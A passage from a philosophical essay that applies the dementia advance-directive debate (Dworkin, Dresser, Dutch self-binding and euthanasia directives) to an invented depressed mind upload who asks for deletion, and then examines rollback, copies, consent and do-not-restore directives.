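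The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, argues that we should respect people's choices, even bad ones, because autonomy protects a person's ability to shape her whole life according to her own values. He rejects the explanation that people usually know their own interests best, since we also let people do things that they themselves think are bad for them, such as smoking. In his view, someone with severe dementia has lost the ability to shape her life, so her present choices no longer have the authority of a competent person's. But her earlier decisions about how her life should end were part of shaping it, so they keep their authority, which Dworkin calls precedent autonomy.

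Dworkin tests the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. Dworkin thinks that if the man is competent when he begs, doctors should give him the blood, because he has changed his mind. But suppose the accident that made him need blood has also left him temporarily deranged, and the doctors are confident that he would be appalled by the transfusion once he recovered. Dworkin thinks giving him blood would then violate his autonomy, even though he is asking for it, because he lacks the capacity to cancel his earlier decision. His expected regret alone would not justify withholding it, since Dworkin would give blood to a competent man who was certain to regret it the next day.

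Dworkin admits that his argument has "austere consequences". If a patient with dementia pleads for treatment that he refused in advance while competent, respect for the patient's autonomy requires doctors to deny it. Dworkin allows that we might find it impossible to refuse him, or have other good reasons to treat him, but insists that doing so would go against the patient's autonomy.

The law professor Rebecca Dresser gives more weight to the patient's present interests. In her early work, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, she argued that a guardian's decision can affect only the present and the future, so it cannot serve interests the patient no longer has. Dworkin later answered by distinguishing experiential interests, in having good experiences, from critical interests, in what one cares about actually happening. A sailor who loved his wooden boat has a critical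 interest in its survival, and his friends can serve that interest after he dies. Similarly, a woman who thought dementia degrading may keep an interest in avoiding it after she has forgotten why.

This explains how a past interest can matter now, but not why it should take priority over a present one. The dead sailor loses nothing if the boat is preserved, whereas a contented patient would lose everything she still enjoys. Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, concluded that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in her life. Dresser (2018), in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, also doubts that people can predict what they will want. Research shows that they often overestimate how much illness or injury would reduce their well-being, and caregivers report that dementia patients often adapt to lives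 they would not have valued before. A healthy person's directive may therefore be based on a mistake that she could discover only by living with dementia, when she may no longer be able to revise the directive.

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska takes a position between the two. A patient with moderate Alzheimer's disease may be too confused to run her own life but still care about her family. Jaworska holds that anyone who can still value things in this way has present interests that outrank her earlier ones. Ines is depressed, but she can probably still value things.

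None of these arguments lets the healthy Ines of eight months ago simply overrule Ines now. Dworkin requires an actual earlier decision that foresaw the present circumstances, and Ines made none. If she is competent, he would also have to treat her request as a new decision, like the competent Witness's plea. If depression has taken away her capacity, she is closer to the deranged Witness, and an earlier written instruction not to delete her would have bound the operator. On Dresser's approach, a guardian would consider the life Ines has ahead of her, including her present misery and her chance of recovery.

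### Whether the two are one person

Dworkin assumes that the patient is the same person who signed the directive, and says he would have to abandon many of his conclusions otherwise. Derek Parfit gave the best-known reason for doubt in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection, not identity itself. People are directly connected to their earlier selves when they remember an experience, carry out an old intention or keep a trait, and these links overlap to form longer chains. If hardly any links join a patient to the person who signed, the directive begins to look like one person's instructions for treating somebody else.

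Philosophers disagree about how much authority an advance directive has if dementia weakens or breaks the link between the signer and the later patient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock hold that the signer has no authority over a different person. But if the patient is no longer a person, they give the signer something like a property right, comparable to the right to decide what happens to one's corpse. Critics find that hard to accept when the patient is still conscious. Jeff McMahan accepts that the signer and the patient are the same individual, but thinks her earlier and later selves have less reason to care about each other as the links between them weaken.

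The challenge is weak in Ines's case because she is only eight months removed from her healthy saved state and should remember nearly all of the life it contains. If the challenge succeeded, it would help her, because the healthy Ines would have no more right than a stranger to decide what happens to her. It would matter much more for a fast upload. After eight months at a hundred times ordinary speed, a person would be almost 67 subjective years removed from their saved state.

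### Binding oneself to treatment

People whose illness comes and goes sometimes want their earlier wishes to prevail. In a self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, a person consents in advance to compulsory treatment during a later episode, when she expects to refuse it.

The Netherlands is one of very few countries with a law on self-binding directives. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) explains that the writer must be at least 16 and that an independent doctor must confirm her capacity. She must state what treatment she should receive, when it should start, how long it may last and when it must stop. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025) adds that a second psychiatrist must review the case and a judge must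 authorise the treatment. She can revoke the directive only under the conditions that applied when she made it, so she cannot revoke it while she lacks capacity.

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed a British survey that asked whether an advance care plan should stand even if the person who wrote it no longer agreed with it during an episode. Of 932 people with bipolar disorder, 77 per cent thought this a good idea. Among the 565 who gave usable reasons, 82 per cent were in favour, and most of these said that illness distorted their thinking. One wrote that "in a depressive state I want to die, when I'm not I don't". Of the same 565, 12 per cent were against, and some of them regarded the decisions they made while ill as valid. Fewer than 6 per cent of the people on the charity's mailing list completed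 the survey, so the percentages may not represent people with bipolar disorder in general, but many respondents who had been both well and ill wanted their healthy judgment to prevail.

Few Dutch patients have written a self-binding directive, although the law has allowed it since 2008. For *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (2023), van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues interviewed 21 people with experience of these directives, including seven patients who had one. Most of the patients valued the control it gave them, but the directives sometimes failed in a crisis. One woman had asked in her directive for medication as soon as she entered hospital, but the ward only learned of the directive a week later. In another case the court agreed that treatment should begin at once, but the authorisation missed its three-day target. Scholten and colleagues report that the procedure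 can take more than four weeks. Van Melle and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose to write a directive or help with one were likely to approve of the idea.

Scholten and colleagues compared studies from three countries and found that patients and professionals seldom doubted that the writer of a directive and the later patient were the same person. Both groups worried more that relatives or professionals might influence what the writer asked for. That danger would be serious for an upload drafting a directive with an operator who pays for her hardware.

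Ines could have written such a directive before her depression. It might have asked the operator to treat her for up to a year of her own time and to grant no request for deletion until then. Without a time limit, she would have handed her future to the operator. She would also have written it with less knowledge than many of the people Gergel and colleagues studied, and if this is her first depression, she would have been guessing. One patient told van Melle and colleagues that she had learned more each time she fell ill and had made her directive more specific.

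The directive could not authorise the operator to treat Ines by force while she was competent, but it would give him a good reason to delay deleting her.

### A directive that asks for death

A patient who asks in advance for compulsory treatment can say after she recovers whether she was right to ask, but if she asked for death, nobody can find out whether she was right. Dutch law nevertheless permits advance requests for euthanasia. The Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie's *Inlegvel EuthanasieCode 2018*, guidance from the committees that review euthanasia cases, explains that a competent person of 16 or over may request euthanasia in writing. If she later becomes unable to express her will, a doctor may treat the document as her request.

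The leading case concerned a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia, whose doctor ended her life in a nursing home in The Hague in April 2016. According to Pans (2022), she had signed requests in 2012 and 2015. In the first, she asked for euthanasia to be carried out when she could no longer live at home with her husband but was still to some extent competent. By the time she entered the nursing home, she was no longer competent. She was confused, frightened and angry, cried a great deal and wandered at night, and her wish to die came and went.

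According to DutchNews.nl (2020), she had also written that she wanted to die when she felt "the time was right". The doctor had not discussed the wish with her and secretly put a sedative in her coffee. She sat up during the procedure, which may have been resistance or only a startled reaction, and her son-in-law pushed her back down.

Five bodies ruled on the case in four years, according to *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands* (Buijsen, 2022). The review committee and the disciplinary judges had concerns, chiefly about the wording of the directive. In September 2019 a criminal court acquitted the doctor of murder. *Public prosecutor refers dementia euthanasia case to Supreme Court* (DutchNews.nl, 2019) reports that the court saw no need for a doctor to confirm the wish to die with a patient who cannot respond. The court also supported the use of the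 sedative. Prosecutors accepted the verdict but asked the Supreme Court to clarify the law. This procedure could have no further consequences for the doctor, according to *Supreme Court rules on the first prosecution of a Dutch doctor* (Asscher and van de Vathorst, 2020).

On 21 April 2020 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) confirmed that a doctor may comply with a written euthanasia request from a patient with advanced dementia. If the patient shows signs that do not fit the request, the doctor may have to conclude that she is not in the situation she foresaw, according to the law firm VBK's *Hoge Raad spreekt zich uit arts mag gevolg geven aan schriftelijk euthanasieverzoek* (2020). The usual requirement of unbearable suffering still applies, and the doctor must give it special attention in advanced dementia. Associated Press (2020) reported that Dutch doctors had already acted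 on such requests on rare occasions.

The ruling supports Dworkin less than it first appears to. The court accepted an old document without requiring the patient to confirm it, but a contented patient would not qualify, however clearly she had written, because she would not be suffering unbearably. The woman's case also fits his theory badly. Her 2012 request assumed that she would still be partly competent, and her phrase about the right time left the timing to her later judgment, which she had lost the ability to make. It is doubtful that she ever made the specific decision that precedent autonomy requires.

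### Asking an earlier saved state

The doctor in The Hague could read what her patient had written in 2012, but she could not ask the woman of 2012 what she meant. An operator could come close to asking an earlier Ines by consulting a saved state. Bostrom and Shulman suggest, as one possible safeguard, that earlier saved states of a digital mind evaluate later changes to it and approve or veto them "after observing their effects". They are partly concerned with people who alter their own motives without foreseeing the drawbacks, then refuse to change back because their new motives make them want to stay as they are. LoadBear's contract requires an operator to ask before an edit, while this procedure would have an earlier version of the person judge the edit's results.

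Nobody edited Ines, and vetoing her depression would not cure it. The earlier Ines could give an opinion only on the request Ines made while depressed.

If Ines is competent, the operator should first get her agreement, because the consultation would expose her private life. An outside assessor would then have the operator start a copy of the eight-month-old state, leaving the stored original untouched. The woman who woke would think it was eight months earlier. The assessor would tell her the date, explain that another instance of her was running, and say why he had woken her and what would happen to her afterwards. He would ask whether she was willing to help.

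If she agreed, he would show her the record of the months she had missed, including the four when Ines was well, together with the medical notes, the interviews and a statement from Ines. He might give her a week to take it in. Then he would ask what she would want if she became that ill, whether she had thought about it before, and what would change her mind.

The earlier Ines's answers would help him judge whether depression had changed her values. If the earlier Ines had always thought that one failed treatment would be enough, the illness probably did not create that view. If the request astonished her, he should question the present Ines further. If the present Ines were incapable of deciding, a guardian could hardly find a better source for what she would have chosen. But the answers would not count as precedent autonomy in Dworkin's sense, because the earlier Ines would be giving them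 after the illness began and in response to someone else's questions.

The consultation would create a second woman, healthy and there without having asked to be, alongside the one who wanted to die. The operator could keep the second woman running, which would cost money and leave both women with a claim to the same savings and friends. He could also pause her, perhaps for good, or end her, although she was well and might object. If he ended her after a week, with the state she came from still in storage, how much she would lose would depend on the theory of branching one accepts.

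Bostrom and Shulman describe digital inspectors who search private computers, report any crimes and then discard their memories of the inspection. The earlier Ines might agree to lose her week in the same way. But she would first hear of the terms after waking, whereas an inspector could accept them before starting work.

The operator could avoid most of these difficulties by interviewing each upload whenever he saved her state. He could ask what she would want if she became ill, and whether anyone would be allowed to run the saved state to ask its advice. The interview would take perhaps an hour and could be done without creating another person. It would also provide the actual earlier decision that Dworkin asks for.

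The earlier Ines might want to keep running, and permanent deletion would include her, so agreeing to it would mean approving her own destruction. If she expected the assessor to end her once she had answered, she would have a reason to delay. She might even support deleting the present Ines if she could take over her life. The assessor could remove these incentives by promising to keep her running whatever she said. But an instance of Ines would then survive, and the present Ines could not have the permanent deletion she wanted. If the present Ines is competent, she could reasonably refuse a consultation on those terms.

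The earlier Ines would also know the depression only from the record. Dresser's warning about predictions applies to her, though she may err in the opposite direction. People adapt to many disabilities, but depression can take away the capacity for enjoyment, so a healthy person may underestimate how bad it is. The present Ines knows what the illness is like but may be unable to imagine feeling well again. The best adviser would be an Ines who had recovered and remembered both conditions, but she will exist only if a treatment works or the illness passes.

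Whoever chooses which saved state to consult could determine the answer. Ines has two saved states. The healthy one would probably oppose her deletion, while the one from two months into her depression might support it. An operator with a weekly archive would have more to choose from, including states saved just after a wedding or a funeral. To limit this, operators could agree in advance to use the latest state from before the first symptoms, let an outsider select it, start it only once, and record everything the assessor showed it. But somebody would still have to date the first symptoms, and two honest psychiatrists might choose different months.

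An assessor should treat the earlier Ines's answer as evidence, and wake her only if letters, records and interviews leave a serious doubt that she could resolve. Doctors cannot wake an earlier self of a living patient, so they must rely on what the patient said or wrote.

### Which wish should decide

An operator could follow a person's present wish, follow their earlier wish, or delete them only if they wanted deletion both earlier and now. The table compares the mistakes each rule allows when the wishes differ.

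| Rule | She now asks for deletion but earlier wanted to live | She now wants to live but earlier asked for deletion |
|---|---|---|
| The present wish decides | The operator may delete someone whose wish came from an illness and would have passed. | She may live on in a condition that she had good reason to reject. |
| The earlier wish decides | The operator may keep someone running although she has a settled wish to end. | The operator may delete someone who is enjoying her life. |
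| Both must agree | The operator may keep someone running although she has a settled wish to end. | She may live on in a condition that she had good reason to reject. |

For Ines, requiring both wishes to agree has the same result as letting the earlier wish decide, because either rule gives her healthy self a veto. The rules differ when someone who once asked for deletion is now content. Only the earlier-wish rule would then end her life, which is a strong reason to reject it. Dworkin would reply that her earlier decision expressed the values she had lived by, but if she had misjudged what the condition would be like, she would bear all the harm.

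In an invented example, 100 depressed uploads ask for permanent deletion, and the wish would pass in 60 of them and last in the other 40. If the operator follows their present wishes, 60 people who would have changed their minds are deleted. Suppose instead that each person's healthy saved state can veto the deletion, and that these states would agree to it for six of the 60 and 20 of the 40. The veto would then prevent 54 mistaken deletions but keep 20 people running against a lasting wish. The operator could correct those 20 mistakes later, though not the suffering in the meantime, but could never reverse a permanent deletion. The real numbers might be much less favourable, since nobody has ever consulted a saved state.

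However, the veto should not be permanent. If the assessor woke the same saved state again in ten years and showed it the same record, it would probably give much the same answer. Ines would have lived another ten years and might have tried several more treatments. A permanent veto would put her under the control of someone who could learn nothing from what had happened to her since.

A conflict between the two wishes should give the operator a reason to wait, but only up to a fixed limit. He could decline to delete Ines until she had tried the few further treatments that a fair treatment-first rule would require, and then ask her again. If she were competent and still wanted deletion, her earlier wish not to be deleted should no longer count as a reason to refuse. If she had lost capacity, the wishes she had while well could guide her treatment, but they should never be enough to justify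 deleting her if she now wanted to live.

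## What ends when one copy is deleted

In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, published in March 2026, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines Shriya, a conscious AI person who pays for a backup of her mind every year. She dies in a parachuting accident. A week later a new Shriya arrives, started from a backup made five months earlier. She says it feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke in August, and she will have to retake her knitting course. Schwitzgebel then supposes that this second Shriya falls into an unrelenting depression and ends her life in the hope that a third, started from a backup made before the depression, will be happier. He asks whether that is suicide.

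He does not answer the question. Shriya intends her own experience to stop, which would ordinarily settle it. But she also expects someone with her character and most of her memories to carry on, and she acts partly for that person's sake. If the second and third Shriyas are the same person, the second has given up some months of her life to escape an illness, but if they are not, she has died and left her place to somebody else. Living people have no saved states, so none of Shriya's reasoning applies to them.

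Her plan could also fail to achieve what she wants. Ines's last healthy state dates from four months before she fell ill. If she followed Shriya's example, the new instance would have the same brain and might be four months away from the same depression. If something in her life had caused the illness, friends could warn the new instance and help her change it, but they might also be able to help the Ines who is ill now in the same way.

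### Death, amnesia or something in between

Whether Shriya has died depends partly on how one counts persons. On the separate-persons view, two instances started from the same saved state are different people as soon as their experiences differ. Schwitzgebel has Shriya use an argument for this view to stay out of prison. Suppose the first Shriya committed a crime in July, after the March backup, and then died. The restored Shriya points out that a duplicate started straight after the backup would not be responsible for what the other Shriya did in July, and that she differs from that duplicate only in having started later. If she is right, a rollback ends one woman and starts another, who is more like her sister, rather than returning anyone to an earlier condition.

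The strict version of this view is hard to accept. It implies that if a server crashed and the operator started a new instance of Ines from a state saved one second earlier, Ines would have died, because she had lived through a second that the new instance had not. A defender can reply that one second is too short to matter, but then has to say how long a gap would matter, which is difficult without admitting that survival is a matter of degree.

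On the branching view, one person can continue in several instances at once. Parfit prepared the way for this view by imagining a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds a replica in each of two other places. *Replication Ethics*, by the physicist Adrian Kent, recounts that Parfit denied this would be as bad as death: "Two does not equal zero." Parfit thought that if he were the traveller, he would be neither replica, since he could not be identical with both. But he would have the relation that matters in ordinary survival with each of them, so he thought division would be about as good as ordinary survival.

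Branching identity goes further than Parfit by holding that the traveller continues in both replicas. Cerullo accepts it, and an article from Carboncopies, an organisation founded by the neuroscientist Randal Koene, defends it for uploading that leaves the original brain intact. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It’s a Feature* reaches a similar view by distinguishing a type, such as a novel, from its tokens, the printed copies. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, in which case a person could have many instances, as a book has many copies. Goldwater adds that this conflicts with the leading theories of personal identity, which treat a mind as a single concrete thing.

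Deleting one copy of an upload would destroy months of life that no other copy had lived. The comparison with a book makes this loss look small, because burning one copy of a novel destroys only the notes in its margins. Unlike a book, the upload could also object to being deleted.

On the branching view, rollback resembles amnesia. A woman who loses five months of memory to a head injury has survived, and a restored upload might remember exactly as much as she does. But amnesia often leaves behind skills, habits and changes of character that began in the forgotten period, and a rollback removes those too. The restored upload and the instance she replaces both continue the life recorded in the saved state, but she inherits nothing from that instance. If the operator deletes the instance of Ines that has lived the eight months since the save, a defender of branching can say that Ines survives,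 but has to admit that nothing she did or became in those months survives with her.

Schwitzgebel suggests that death might instead be a matter of degree. If Shriya were restored at 35 from a ten-year-old backup, she would come back as she was at 25. If her last backup were from age five, a child would return and probably grow into someone very different, which would be much more like death. He also imagines firefighters who can rescue either two ordinary humans or two AI people with backups from seven months ago. He thinks they should probably save the humans, but asks whether that changes if the backups are ten years old.

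Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, allow degrees of identity but treat survival as all or nothing. A man of 80 may share no memories with the child he once was, yet nobody thinks the child died. When surgeons remove half of a patient's brain to treat epilepsy, her doctors and family say that she survived, not that she partly survived. This way of talking is a poor guide to rollback, because the child's life led through every later year to the old man's, whereas Ines's last eight months would have no successor. The degree view is more plausible if it measures how much of a life stops without a successor, rather than how far a new instance differs from the old one.

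Counting months would still be a crude measure. Eight months are about one per cent of Ines's sixty years, but she might have made peace with her brother during one of them. Wiley and Koene report Parfit's view that in intermediate cases the question of whether someone is the same person can be empty, meaning that it has no further answer. Lawmakers would then have to choose a line for rollback, much as they choose a voting age.

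The table gives what the person running now would lose on each view.

| Act | Separate-persons view | Branching view | Degree view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | No experience, provided somebody restarts her. If nobody does, her whole future. | No experience, provided somebody restarts her. If nobody does, she continues only in any other running branch. | No experience, provided somebody restarts her. If nobody does, as much as deletion would take. |
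| Rollback | Her whole future. A different person, very like her, starts from the saved state. | Everything she has learned and become since the saved state. She herself survives. | A part of her, which is small after a week and large after ten years. |
| Deletion with a recent saved state | Her whole future, even if somebody later starts the saved state. | A short stretch of her life if somebody starts the saved state. If nobody does and she has no other branch, her whole future. | A small part of her if somebody starts the saved state. If nobody does and no similar instance is running, everything. |
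| Permanent deletion | Her whole future. If three instances were running, three people die. | Her whole future in every branch. One person dies, however many instances were running. | Everything, because nothing remains to carry on any part of her. |

A saved state reduces the loss only on the branching and degree views, and only if somebody starts it. If the operator deletes Ines and keeps the archive but never starts it, she loses as much as if he had destroyed the archive too. He should therefore need equally strong evidence of her capacity before deleting her. He cannot call the loss small on the grounds that he might restore her someday, because she asked for permanent deletion so that nobody would.

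None of the three views is settled, and an operator would have to act before one was. Asking for an instance's consent before ending her takes some trouble, which is spent over only a few months of memory if the branching view is correct, but ending her without asking means killing somebody against her will if the separate-persons view is correct. The operator should therefore treat any running instance as a person whose life is at stake, even if he believes that she would survive in another instance.

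### Spare copies

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagines a climber who makes two or three backups of herself before a dangerous expedition, returns unharmed and finds the backups an expensive nuisance. He asks whether destroying them would be murder, something more like suicide, or neither.

It is neither if the backups are only saved states. A state that has not run since it was saved has had no experience of its own and has no plans that the climber does not share. She gives up her protection against accidents, which she is entitled to do. Anyone else who destroyed the backups would wrong her. Schwitzgebel imagines a Dr. Evil who deletes Shriya's backup without her ever noticing or needing it. Schwitzgebel says that Dr. Evil has surely wronged her by putting her at risk, but he is unsure whether to compare the wrong to assault or to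 reckless endangerment.

If the backups have been running while the climber was away, each has had weeks of life that she has not. On the separate-persons view, deleting one against its will is murder. On the branching view, the climber is destroying part of her own life, but "suicide" is a strange word for it because the deleted copy did not choose it.

Some duplicates might not be extra people. In his 2014 talk *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson imagines a computer that runs a simulated brain three times and takes a majority vote, only to correct errors, and he asks whether this creates three consciousnesses. If an operator ran Ines this way and switched off one of the three runs, no memory or intention would disappear, because the runs had never differed. Even on the separate-persons view, none of the three would have diverged from the others. Ines would not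 need to think about death, but her consent might still matter because she would be less protected from errors.

Kent asks whether such duplicates have any value. He imagines Alice, who is 21 and terminally ill. Engineers scan her brain and can then simulate the rest of her life many times, identically, on computers cut off from the outside world, or simulate one life each for many different people. What he calls replication futility is the view that repeating Alice's life adds nothing to the value of running it once. Replication inferiority is the weaker view that the repeats are worth less than new lives would be. Kent finds it hard to escape the intuition that creating a billion identical Alices is worse than creating a billion different people. He adds that if someone promised him an extra year of life, he would be little more grateful to hear that the same year would also run elsewhere.

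Kent extends the argument to copies that are nearly the same. If an exact repeat of Alice's life is worthless, changing the shade of one dot in her vision for a moment could hardly make it valuable. So sufficiently similar lives must together be worth little more than one, and somebody would have to define "sufficiently similar". Kent sees a danger that a measure of similarity might rank some groups of existing humans below others, so he suggests treating any two people now alive as infinitely different for all practical purposes.

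Kent's argument concerns which lives are worth creating, not whether someone may end a life already under way, so it does not give an operator short of hardware permission to delete duplicates. Alice's copies are also sealed off and never diverge, whereas two instances of Ines who could talk to other people would soon have different conversations and different worries. Even if the world would be nearly as good with only one of them, the one the operator proposed to delete could reasonably say that the value of the world was not her reason for wanting to live.

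### Who has to agree

The person whose experience would stop has to agree, and she can agree only for herself. Another instance with the same childhood cannot withdraw her agreement to be paused or deleted, or agree for her if she refuses. This holds on every view of identity. Even if the two instances are one person who has both agreed and refused, the instance who refuses would bear the consequences. An instance who cannot decide for herself needs a guardian. Another instance might advise the guardian well about her values, but should not be the guardian, since that other instance might gain all their savings.

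Before a rollback to an earlier saved copy, the operator needs the consent of the instance now running, because the one who will replace her is still a file and cannot be asked. If the running instance lacks capacity, her guardian might regard rollback as a treatment with severe amnesia as a side effect. But if the two instances are separate persons, the guardian would be authorising her death so that a healthier woman could replace her. The guardian should not take that risk while other treatments remain.

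The operator could store the current state before the rollback, which would then pause the current instance and start an older one. The operator could then undo a mistake, but a depressed Ines would remain in storage, and she may have agreed to the rollback precisely so that no such person would remain. The operator would have to tell her about the stored state beforehand and get her consent to it.

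Rollback also erases a person's memory of what she agreed to. Schwitzgebel's first Shriya promises in July to lecture in China, and the restored Shriya, who doesn't remember promising, dreads going. He thinks perhaps she should keep the promise if the backup was five months old, but maybe not if it was five years old. Consent differs from a promise because a person can withdraw it and needs to know what she is consenting to. If Ines agreed in May to an experimental edit and the operator then rolled her back to March, he would have to ask her again.

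Suppose an upload named Ines refuses an operator's request in May. The operator might be glad to roll her back to her March state, because he could then put the question differently and she would not know she had ever said no. Someone outside his control should therefore keep a record of an upload's refusals and show it to her after any rollback, before he asks her for anything.

Inactive saved states need a different rule because they cannot agree or object. If the person whose life they record is the only instance, she may have them destroyed. If two running instances descend from the same state, neither should be able to order the state's destruction alone, because it protects both of them from accidents. The instructions a person may give in advance about anyone starting her saved states belong with do-not-restore directives.

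### When two instances of Ines disagree

Suppose the operator starts Ines's healthy saved state to ask its advice, and the woman who wakes wants to live. The depressed Ines still asks for permanent deletion, which would now include the healthy Ines. After a fair assessment and a reasonable course of treatment, the depressed Ines may be competent to ask for her own deletion, but she cannot authorise the deletion of the healthy Ines, who is also competent and has refused.

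The depressed Ines can still have much of what she wants. The state saved two months into her depression records a life only she has lived, so she can ask the operator to destroy it when deleting her. The healthy state belongs to both women, and the healthy Ines may want to keep it as a backup. If the depressed Ines only wants nobody to start her in this condition again, deleting her and the later state is enough. If she wants no Ines to exist anywhere, her wish concerns another woman's life, and the operator should refuse that part.

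The healthy Ines has no lasting veto in return. She cannot require someone else to go on suffering because she herself is well.

On the branching view, one person lives in both instances, so Ines survives in the healthy instance when the depressed one is deleted. This makes the deletion a small loss, but it also has the odd result that she cannot end her existence while any other branch wants to continue. The depressed Ines might reply that this survival does not matter to her because she will not experience it. Anyone who accepts that reply concedes much of what the separate-persons view claims.

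An operator who did not want to grant a request for permanent deletion could exploit the disagreement simply by starting another instance, waiting for her to say that she wanted to live, and announcing that the request was now impossible to grant. While a request is pending, the operator should not start another instance unless the person who made the request agrees. A vote among the instances would be no safer, because whoever controls the hardware can add voters by starting more instances. In *The Age of Em*, which tries to predict a world dominated by brain emulations, or "ems", the economist Robin Hanson (2016) concludes that giving each em one vote would work badly even for ordinary politics.

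### Copies who agree to end by evening

Hanson expects deletion to be routine in that world. Ems would compete for work at wages not far above the cost of their hardware. At the start of a working day, a typical em would make short-lived copies of herself, which Hanson calls spurs, and each spur would retire or end by the end of the day. Many of their tasks would take about an hour of subjective time. Spurs would do most of the work because they cut its cost by a factor of two or three, although whatever a spur learned would be lost with her. Hanson says ems would think of a spur that had ended as a part of themselves they had chosen not to remember, rather than as someone who had died.

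Suppose Ines, now recovered, goes to work one morning and agrees to make a spur, a copy of herself who will write a report and then end. Both women remember agreeing. One goes to a meeting while the spur starts the report. At five o'clock the spur finishes it and says she has changed her mind about ending.

The case for holding her to the agreement is fairly strong. Nobody deceived her, the terms were clear, and she knew when she agreed that someone with her memories would be the spur. She would gladly have benefited if she had turned out to be the one at the meeting. On the branching or degree view, she loses less than a day, about as much as people lose after an evening of heavy drinking. If spurs could break such agreements freely, nobody would make them, and some useful work would become impossible. Hanson suggests that spurs could protect privacy in auditing and counselling because they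 would end before they could repeat what they had heard.

But Ines could not know in the morning what it would be like to find that she was the spur. Aaronson's essay describes a similar uncertainty for a traveller who faxes a copy of herself to Mars while the original stays alive. He asks whether she has, at best, even odds of still finding herself on Earth. The spur may refuse at five o'clock what Ines accepted that morning, just as Durham's Copy could object to a life that Durham had chosen.

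Experience would make the morning agreement feel safer than it is. If Ines made one spur every working day for a year, about 250 spurs would end. The Ines who went home each evening would remember the arrangement working perfectly every time, because she had never been the one who ended. In his 2014 talk, Aaronson reports that some people say they would think nothing of being emailed to Mars if they had grown up taking family holidays that way. They might well feel that way, but only copies who had arrived would remember those holidays.

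The calm of Hanson's ems is also weak evidence because employers may select for it. A critical reviewer on Econlib (2016) asks why ems would not mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, workaholics with little personal life who serve their employers without complaint. If they were, nearly every spur might end contentedly, but this would show only whom employers had chosen to copy, as with the uploads who accepted harsh contracts.

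The agreement should still have some force. The operator may rely on it if the spur does not object at five o'clock, when someone asks her plainly and she is fit to answer. It can also bind her to lesser duties if she is not deleted. A spur who has audited a stranger's accounts may have to keep them secret and accept limits on whom she talks to, since she took the job on those terms. But an agreement she made before she existed as a separate instance does not entitle anyone to delete her over her objection.

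A spur who refuses could be retired to a slower speed. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to her speed, so slow retirement would be very cheap. If one in fifty of the 250 spurs Ines makes each year changed her mind, she would have five more to support each year. Running five spurs at a hundredth of normal speed would add about 5 per cent to the cost of running Ines herself, and the total would grow as retired spurs accumulated. Ines should set the money aside before she makes her first spur. Living so slowly would be lonely, so a retired spur should also be free to earn enough to run faster.

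The rule is harder on someone who makes spurs while she is ill. A severely depressed Ines might readily agree that her spur should end by evening, and the spur might agree just as readily when the time came. Their answers would be consistent, but both would come from the same illness. The operator would need the same evidence of capacity from the spur as from anyone else who asked him to end her life, and he could not get it in an afternoon.

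## Restoring a person and refusing restoration

If the operator deletes Ines but a saved state survives, whoever holds it can start it at any time, and she can no longer give or refuse permission. The holder might make the mistake of restoring someone who had refused, or of destroying or indefinitely storing someone who would have wanted to come back.

Cryonics has already raised both possibilities, although nobody has yet revived a preserved person. In a 1998 mailing-list exchange, Kathryn Aegis asked whether relatives could preserve "Uncle Sid" even if he had thought the whole idea was nuts. A BMJ blog post describes an English case with the opposite risk. JS, a dying girl, wanted cryonic preservation, and Mr Justice Peter Jackson allowed her mother to make the arrangements and barred her father from intervening. If her father had stopped them, JS would have lost whatever small chance preservation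 gave her, and no later court could have reversed that loss.

A do-not-restore directive is a person's instruction that nobody start any saved state of them or their preserved brain. The nearest existing equivalent is an instruction refusing CPR, the emergency procedure for a stopped heart. A contributor called Mark made this comparison in reply to Aegis. He wrote that nobody has to consent to CPR because rescuers presume that people want to live unless they have said otherwise beforehand.

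The comparison with emergency rescue supports preserving people who left no instructions, but offers much less support for reviving them. A rescuer has only minutes to act, while the holder of a saved state can spend years reading the person's letters and questioning her friends, and she will not experience the wait. The comparison also doesn't help Uncle Sid's relatives if he had told them his opinion.

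It is unclear how much legal force a directive would have. In *Cryopreservation and current legal problems*, Mullock and Romanis describe cryonics in England and Wales as permitted but with little law governing it.

### The argument from reversibility

In *Cryonics for all?*, the philosopher Tena Thau (2020) asks whether governments should pay for, encourage or even require people's cryonic preservation. She starts from a general duty to benefit others. She answers the objection that some of these policies would violate autonomy by arguing that autonomy counts in their favour.

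An argument from reversibility can support preserving a person even if she might later wish that nobody had restored her. If she is restored, she can still choose to end her life, but if her brain has decayed, she cannot choose anything. Preservation therefore leaves her more choices. Robert Ettinger, who first seriously proposed cryonics, similarly reassured doubters in 1964 that anyone who disliked the future could end their life there or "climb back into the freezer", as the philosopher Daniel Story recounts in *Cryonics* (2024).

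The argument looks even stronger for uploads. Suppose the operator started Ines's healthy saved state, explained what had happened and asked whether she wanted to keep running. If she said no, he could delete her, and his mistake would have put her through a few days she didn't want. If he never asked, he might have deprived her of forty good years.

But being able to undo an act does not entitle anyone to do it to a person who has refused. A surgeon may not put an implant into an unwilling patient just because it can be removed later. Ending one's life is also much harder than declining to be restored. Story points out that deeply miserable people may be unwilling to end their lives even when they can, so some restored people would go on living lives they had been right to refuse.

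Compulsory preservation is easier to defend than compulsory restoration, because a person in storage feels nothing. However, she would have to trust everyone who might ever have custody of her, and someone may refuse preservation for that reason.

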